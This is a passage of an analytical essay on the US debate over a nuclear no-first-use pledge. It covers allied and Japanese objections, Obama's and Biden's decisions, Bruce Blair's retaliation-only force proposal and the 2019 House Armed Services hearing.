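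The 1970 study did partly support Carter's theory, noting that France and China built their own weapons because they lacked confidence in American and Soviet protection. Romei adds that when Japanese politicians talk about going nuclear, they are often trying to get stronger guarantees from Washington. Such talk may reflect Japan's anxiety more than its plans.

Japanese politicians have continued to raise the subject of nuclear weapons even though the United States kept the first-use option. On February 27, 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Abe suggested discussing an arrangement to share American nuclear weapons. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Defense Minister Nobuo Kishi, Abe's younger brother, rejected the suggestion on March 1. In July 2026 another defense minister, Koizumi, referred to discussions about nuclear weapons and drew strong reactions from survivors of the atomic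 bombings, according to a reporter's question in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press Regarding Her Attendance*. Prime Minister Takaichi said that August that Japan "is adhering to" its three non-nuclear principles, but did not clearly promise to keep them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Takaichi Faces Controversy Over Remarks on 'Three Non-Nuclear Principles' in Nagasaki*.

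Keeping the option of first use has evidently not settled the question of whether Japan should build its own nuclear weapons. Carter was right that anxious allies might consider building them, but there is little evidence that a no-first-use pledge would have been the deciding factor.

### Supporters who wanted to wait

Some people who agreed with Cartwright and Blair about the policy thought Obama should not adopt it yet. In *Not Just Yet for No First Use* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, dismissed most of the arguments against a pledge. He thought allies who expected the United States to use nuclear weapons first were "attached to a fiction", and that it was far-fetched to expect them to rush to build their own. But Putin had annexed Crimea, and Trump was questioning whether the United States should defend NATO members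 that did not pay enough. Krepon reluctantly concluded that the allies were too frightened for a change in 2016, and wanted to wait until Trump was defeated.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, and Scott Sagan, who had co-written the Iran survey, also favored an eventual pledge. According to CISAC's *The common-sense fix that American nuclear policy needs*, they thought the pledge should follow detailed military planning and close consultation with allies, a job for the next administration. In the meantime, they wanted Obama to adopt a "nuclear necessity principle", which would rule out nuclear attacks on any target that conventional weapons could reliably destroy.

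The Lewis-Sagan rule would have restricted the targets of American nuclear strikes, whether in first use or in retaliation, which a no-first-use pledge does not limit. It would have allowed first use when conventional weapons were inadequate, which might have reassured allies worried about losing a conventional war. But it would also have left open a first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, because hardened missile silos would have remained permissible nuclear targets.

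Schneidmiller reported that James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a different compromise, in which Obama would reserve first use for "existential threats" to the United States or its allies, including an imminent nuclear attack.

Leaving no first use to the next president made sense only if that president wanted to adopt it. Donald Trump, who won the election, called for expanding American nuclear capability.

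### Obama's decision and US policy since

On September 5 the New York Times reported that Obama would probably abandon the idea. The summary in Carnegie Endowment's *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2016) attributes this to several senior administration officials, who said top advisers had warned that a pledge could undermine allies and embolden Russia and China. Later that month, Blair still treated the matter as open. In a passage quoted in Ploughshares Fund's *Obama's Choice on No First Use*, he wrote that an internal review had reached the Oval Office and the choice was now Obama's. Obama left office in January 2017 without adopting the pledge.

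Some later accounts attribute Obama's decision mostly to Japan's opposition. In April 2021 a Tokyo newspaper quoted a former State Department official saying that the administration had abandoned no first use "due to opposition from Japan", according to Japan Press Weekly's *Japan opposes possible US policy of 'no-first use of nuclear weapons'* (2021). The 2016 reporting suggests that Japan was one of several obstacles. European allies and three cabinet members also opposed the policy, and the Journal's sources thought Obama would want to avoid a controversy during an election.

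In a speech on nuclear policy in Washington on January 11, 2017, nine days before leaving office, Vice President Joe Biden said it was hard to imagine a plausible situation in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first. He said he and Obama were confident they could deter non-nuclear threats by other means. Biden also believed that the sole purpose of the nuclear arsenal should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. Obama had therefore apparently accepted Cartwright and Blair's premise about conventional strength but still did not declare a no-first-use policy.

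The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in February 2018, rejected no first use and stated the first-use option more explicitly than the Obama administration had. It said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians, infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear forces.

After becoming president in 2021, Biden asked the allies again about no first use. *Japan Should Support America in Adopting ‘No 1st Use’ Nuclear Policy* (2021), a Japanese editorial translated by Watching America, reported that their responses were overwhelmingly negative. This time Japan objected openly, with Chief Cabinet Secretary Katsunobu Kato saying in April that relying on no first use would make it difficult to fully ensure Japan's security. On December 9 the Financial Times reported that American officials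 had told allies Biden would not adopt the policy. A Japanese government spokesman made a similar statement the next day, according to Kuchimoto and Higuchi's *Japan’s Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara indicates policy outlining no first use* (2021).

The Biden administration released its Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022. It had considered both no-first-use and sole purpose, and concluded that either would carry an "unacceptable level of risk" because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. It added that some allies were especially vulnerable to such attacks. The review returned to the "fundamental role" wording of 2010 and kept sole purpose as a goal to work toward with allies.

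## Blair's fuller case, and whether a pledge would be believed

Two months before the op-ed, *How Obama Could Revolutionize Nuclear Weapons Strategy Before He Goes* (Blair, 2016) called for both a no-first-use pledge and an end to launch on warning. Excerpts from Ploughshares Fund show that, after talking to administration officials, Blair believed Obama would soon announce the pledge. He only hoped that Obama would also give up launch on warning and rely on weapons and command systems that could absorb an attack and still retaliate. Obama neither made the pledge nor ended launch on warning.

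Blair paired them because a pledge alone gives a leader no more time to decide. Blair and colleagues later wrote that a Russian president must decide within two to four minutes of ground radars detecting incoming missiles, and that commanders in Moscow could then fire the silo missiles in 20 seconds. That leaves the president little time to consider a US pledge.

On September 28, 2016, when Obama was reportedly about to drop the idea, Blair published a second Politico article, "The Flimsy Case Against No-First-Use of Nuclear Weapons." Miller and Payne (2016) replied five days later in *The Arrogance of Ideology*. Franklin Miller had spent 22 years in senior Pentagon posts and four on the National Security Council staff, and Payne had been arguing against a pledge since July. They accuse Blair of trying to "browbeat and shame" the president, so their hostile reply is not a neutral guide to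 Blair's article.

By their account, Blair ridiculed the advice of Carter, Kerry and Moniz and dismissed the allies' protests. He cited polls of Western European elites as evidence that NATO members had no stake in the existing policy, and argued that a pledge would improve Obama's legacy. He pointed out that nuclear weapons do not protect against cyberattacks, covert operations or "little green men", the soldiers without insignia whom Russia had used in Crimea.

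Miller and Payne answered that nobody had ever meant nuclear weapons to deter such things, and compared the complaint to criticizing tanks for not sinking submarines. This is fair, but it also limits what a pledge could give up, since by their own description the first-use threat covers only major conventional attacks and weapons of mass destruction. They had better evidence on Europe than Blair's polls, because the leaders of all 28 NATO countries had backed the existing policy at a summit in Warsaw that summer. Blair later made modest use of the article, citing it in the 2018 report for the claim that Obama's presidency "laid the groundwork" for a pledge.

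### A force built only to retaliate

The 2018 report expanded Blair's two reforms into three rules. The United States would never use nuclear weapons first. If it retaliated, it would not aim at the enemy's nuclear forces. It would also keep no weapons ready for immediate launch, a posture Blair called a hair trigger.

Blair and colleagues wanted to aim only at the things that keep a government in power and pay for it, such as leadership bunkers, banking and communications networks, power plants, refineries and metal works. Planners who target missile silos want to fire early, because hitting a silo does little good once its missile has been launched. Refineries and power plants can still be hit later, so the United States would have less reason to hurry. It would also not need to match new Russian missiles with more warheads of its own, which is why Blair and colleagues thought it could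 make its cuts without waiting for Russia.

They estimated how many aimpoints, or places to direct a weapon, American war plans treated as priorities:

| Type of target | Russia | China | North Korea | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | 325 | 85 | 50 | 460 |
| Industry that sustains a war | 136 | 136 | 20 | 292 |
| Leadership | 110 | 33 | 10 | 153 |
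| Total | 571 | 254 | 80 | 905 |

Removing the first row leaves 445. These figures are Blair's own estimates. He said, though, that he thought Pentagon planning was in line with them, in testimony published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Outside Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Posture Update* (2019).

Blair assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could deal with 30 percent of the 445 targets, leaving about 312 for nuclear warheads. Each of the Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would carry 16 missiles with eight warheads apiece, or 128 warheads. Three submarines at sea would carry 384, about 70 more than necessary. The Navy planned to build 12 submarines, but Blair wanted five, which would carry 640 warheads in total. Two of the five would normally stay in port but could go to sea in a crisis.

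The 30 percent is doubtful, since Blair and colleagues admit that conventional forces might not survive a conventional war that preceded the nuclear one. But the plan hardly depends on it. If conventional weapons contributed nothing, four submarines at sea with 512 warheads could cover all 445 targets, and the fleet would need six submarines instead of five. Blair and colleagues also thought 445 targets was far more than deterrence required, because they believed Russia's leaders would consider the loss of a handful of cities unacceptable.

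Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, worried about relying on three submarines and asked Blair at the 2019 hearing whether Russia would simply hunt them down. Blair replied that there was no credible intelligence that a submarine on patrol was vulnerable or would become so in the foreseeable future. Miller thought a much smaller fleet would have to operate from one base instead of two, which would leave it one less ocean to hide in. Loading more warheads onto each missile would shorten its range and shrink the patrol area further. Blair and colleagues had partly addressed the range problem by calculating that a missile with eight of the Navy's lighter warheads could fly 6,000 miles and reach almost any target from just outside port. They planned to keep both bases and wanted backup ports in case an attack destroyed both.

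The plan drops the targets farthest from civilians, which is a more uncomfortable problem. Russia's silos are mostly in remote places, while many of its refineries, power plants and banking centers are in or near cities. Blair and colleagues concede that their strategy is no easier to defend under the law of war than the existing one, except that it would use fewer weapons. They wanted the president to be able to start with conventional attacks, or with nuclear attacks on isolated bunkers.

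The bombers the op-ed had relied on became a reserve of 40, kept off alert with their 450 warheads in central storage. They would go on runway alert only if something threatened the submarine fleet, such as a reactor flaw or a breakthrough in finding submarines. Cartwright evidently accepted the change, since Global Zero's *Fmr. Nuclear Launch Officer Tells Congress to Take Up 'No First Use'* lists him as endorsing the deterrence-only approach.

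### The credibility dilemma

Even if the force were well designed, other countries might not believe the pledge. In a September 2016 paper, Miller and Payne criticized an article by Daryl Kimball and Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association. Kimball and Reif had argued, like Cartwright and Blair, that a pledge would calm Russia and China in a crisis, but they had conceded that "of course" other countries could never be sure the United States would keep its word. Miller and Payne replied that a pledge could calm Russia and China only if they deeply believed it, so the concession negated the pledge's main benefit.

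If Russia and China did believe the pledge, they could launch non-nuclear attacks without fearing nuclear retaliation, as Payne had warned in July. This creates a dilemma for supporters, because a pledge calms no one unless adversaries believe it, but their belief weakens deterrence.

Miller and Payne's evidence that nuclear threats deter non-nuclear attacks came mostly from the 1991 Gulf War. They cited studies of Iraqi sources which found that American nuclear weapons had at least helped to dissuade Saddam Hussein from using chemical and biological weapons. They wrote that how an enemy judges an American threat depends on the enemy and the stakes, and that Kimball and Reif had presented guesses as facts. Miller and Payne acknowledged that their own side was speculating too and could not prove that a pledge would destroy deterrence.

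The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it treats two fears as one. A Russian leader might fear that the United States is about to destroy Russia's missiles in a surprise attack, and also that it would use a nuclear weapon against a Russian army invading Estonia. The surprise attack would take hundreds of warheads, ready to fire at once, while stopping the army might take only one. If the United States gave up the ability to launch the surprise attack but kept its submarines, Russia could feel safer from a first strike and still be unsure how the United States would respond to an invasion.

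### Changing the forces

Blair and colleagues claimed less for the pledge than Kimball and Reif had. They said it might not remove all suspicion but could greatly reduce fear of a sudden first strike. To answer doubts about its credibility, they wanted to change nuclear forces so that such a strike would be impossible.

On their figures, the United States in 2018 had about 380 land-based missiles ready to launch, plus about 400 warheads on four submarines. That is nearly 800 warheads, and they thought roughly 270 could decapitate Russia. They proposed an agreement to cut each country to 200–250 warheads on alert within seven years, and eventually to none. They wanted submarines at sea to need 24 to 72 hours of preparation before they could launch, which was already British practice. Crews could remove and store the electrical parts that eject missiles from their tubes. The United States would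 also stop tracking Russian and Chinese mobile missiles and submarines once they had left their bases, since it would have to find them to carry out a first strike.

Other countries could see only some of these changes. Russian satellites could watch the United States dismantle its silos, but they could not see whether a submarine crew had put away the parts, and the submarine's safety depends on Russia not knowing where it is. The three submarines at sea would carry 384 warheads, well above Blair's threshold of 270, so only the preparation time would prevent a sudden strike. Russia would largely have to take that on trust. Cartwright's 2012 commission had avoided this problem by putting fewer warheads on patrol than it thought a decapitating strike would require.

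Longer preparation times also fit badly with Blair's warnings about command networks. He told the House committee that the command system would collapse within 24 hours in a nuclear war. If submarines needed one to three days to get ready, the order to fire might never reach them. Blair made repairing the networks his top priority for spending, but the 2018 report lists the longer preparation times as a near-term step. Repairing the networks first would be safer.

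The Pentagon objected that both sides might race to ready their weapons in a crisis, and the faster one might be tempted to attack. Blair and his colleagues replied that winning the race would be worthless if the loser could still retaliate a day or two later. That is right as long as the loser's submarines and command system survive.

Holdren's point that adversaries assume the worst resolves only half of the dilemma. It implies that a pledge would weaken deterrence little, but also that it would not reassure adversaries much unless the forces changed as well. His own case still holds because most of it doesn't depend on Russia or China believing the pledge. He argued that when the country with the strongest conventional forces in history says it needs nuclear weapons against non-nuclear attacks, it gives every weaker country the same excuse. He also wanted Washington to stop building weapons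 meant to make first use believable, because rivals respond by building more of their own.

### What China's pledge suggests

For most of the time since China pledged no first use in 1964, its forces were consistent with that pledge. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2018 that China kept almost all of its roughly 200 warheads at a single location, separate from the missiles that would carry them. This was even more restrained than what Blair proposed for the United States.

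China's pledge does not seem to have reassured American planners much. By Blair's estimate, they still assigned 85 aimpoints to China's nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, with two warheads for every missile silo. Planners prepare for what an enemy could do as well as what they expect, so this doesn't prove they thought China was lying. But Miller told the House Armed Services Committee that intelligence made the pledge "very questionable" and that an authoritarian government could abandon it in a moment. He did not describe the intelligence. When Blair mentioned that China had offered a mutual pledge to everyone and that only Russia had accepted, Representative Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican, said he had very little confidence in the two countries' agreement.

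China's forces have become weaker evidence that it would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Blair and colleagues expected its arsenal to stay below about 300 warheads for the foreseeable future, but the Pentagon now estimates more than 600. A larger arsenal doesn't break the promise, but its small size was one of the better reasons to believe it, and Beijing was free to change that. An American president could likewise reverse many of the changes Blair wanted, although rebuilding 400 missile silos would take much longer than withdrawing a pledge.

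### The argument before Congress

Blair and Miller debated the pledge before the House committee on March 6, 2019. Blair testified that no-first-use was "axiomatic" because deterrence means threatening to respond to an attack, not to begin one. He called no-first-use the operational side of sole purpose.

This is true only if the attack is nuclear. A threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons is also a threat to respond, and Miller told the committee that American policy was to deter "nuclear and major conventional attack". Blair's definition therefore assumed his conclusion. Sole purpose also doesn't quite imply no first use, since it would still allow a nuclear first strike on missiles that are about to launch. Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, complained near the end of the hearing that the participants had not agreed on what deterrence was.

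Miller was not a reflexive defender of large arsenals. He had led reviews under both Presidents Bush that made deep cuts in strategic weapons. When Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him why a pledge would be destabilizing, he gave four reasons:

- Allies had relied for decades on an American promise to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to end a conventional war in Europe, and would doubt their safety without it.
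- Some of those allies could build their own nuclear weapons.
- Russia and China would not change their own policies.
- Neither country would believe the pledge, so it would not help in a crisis.

Carter and the allies had raised the first two objections in 2016. On the third, Blair agreed with Miller about Russia. Representative Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican, asked whether Russia's nuclear strategy would stay the same after an American pledge. Blair said it would, because Russia relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its conventional weakness. This was a significant concession, since Blair wanted all nine nuclear-armed countries to adopt the rule. A pledge might still make Russia less afraid of an American first strike, even if Russia kept its own option to use nuclear weapons first.

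Miller's fourth reason conflicts with his wider case, because a pledge that Russia and China did not believe would not weaken deterrence. Yet in his opening statement he said that no-first-use would "undercut deterrence" while having no effect on Russia or China. He could have avoided the contradiction by resting his case on the allies. They might believe the pledge and be alarmed by it, while adversaries doubted it and were not reassured.

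The committee's leaders argued about uncertainty. Mac Thornberry of Texas, the senior Republican, said he could not imagine the United States using nuclear weapons first, but he didn't want to tell the Russians that because he thought having to guess would make them more cautious. Adam Smith of Washington, the Democratic chairman, also saw no case for going first, but said there was a downside to having an adversary "completely freaked out" about what the United States might do. Thornberry replied that he wanted only uncertainty, and Smith called that fair. Neither raised the possibility of changing U.S. forces so that an invader would still have to guess but Russia would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.
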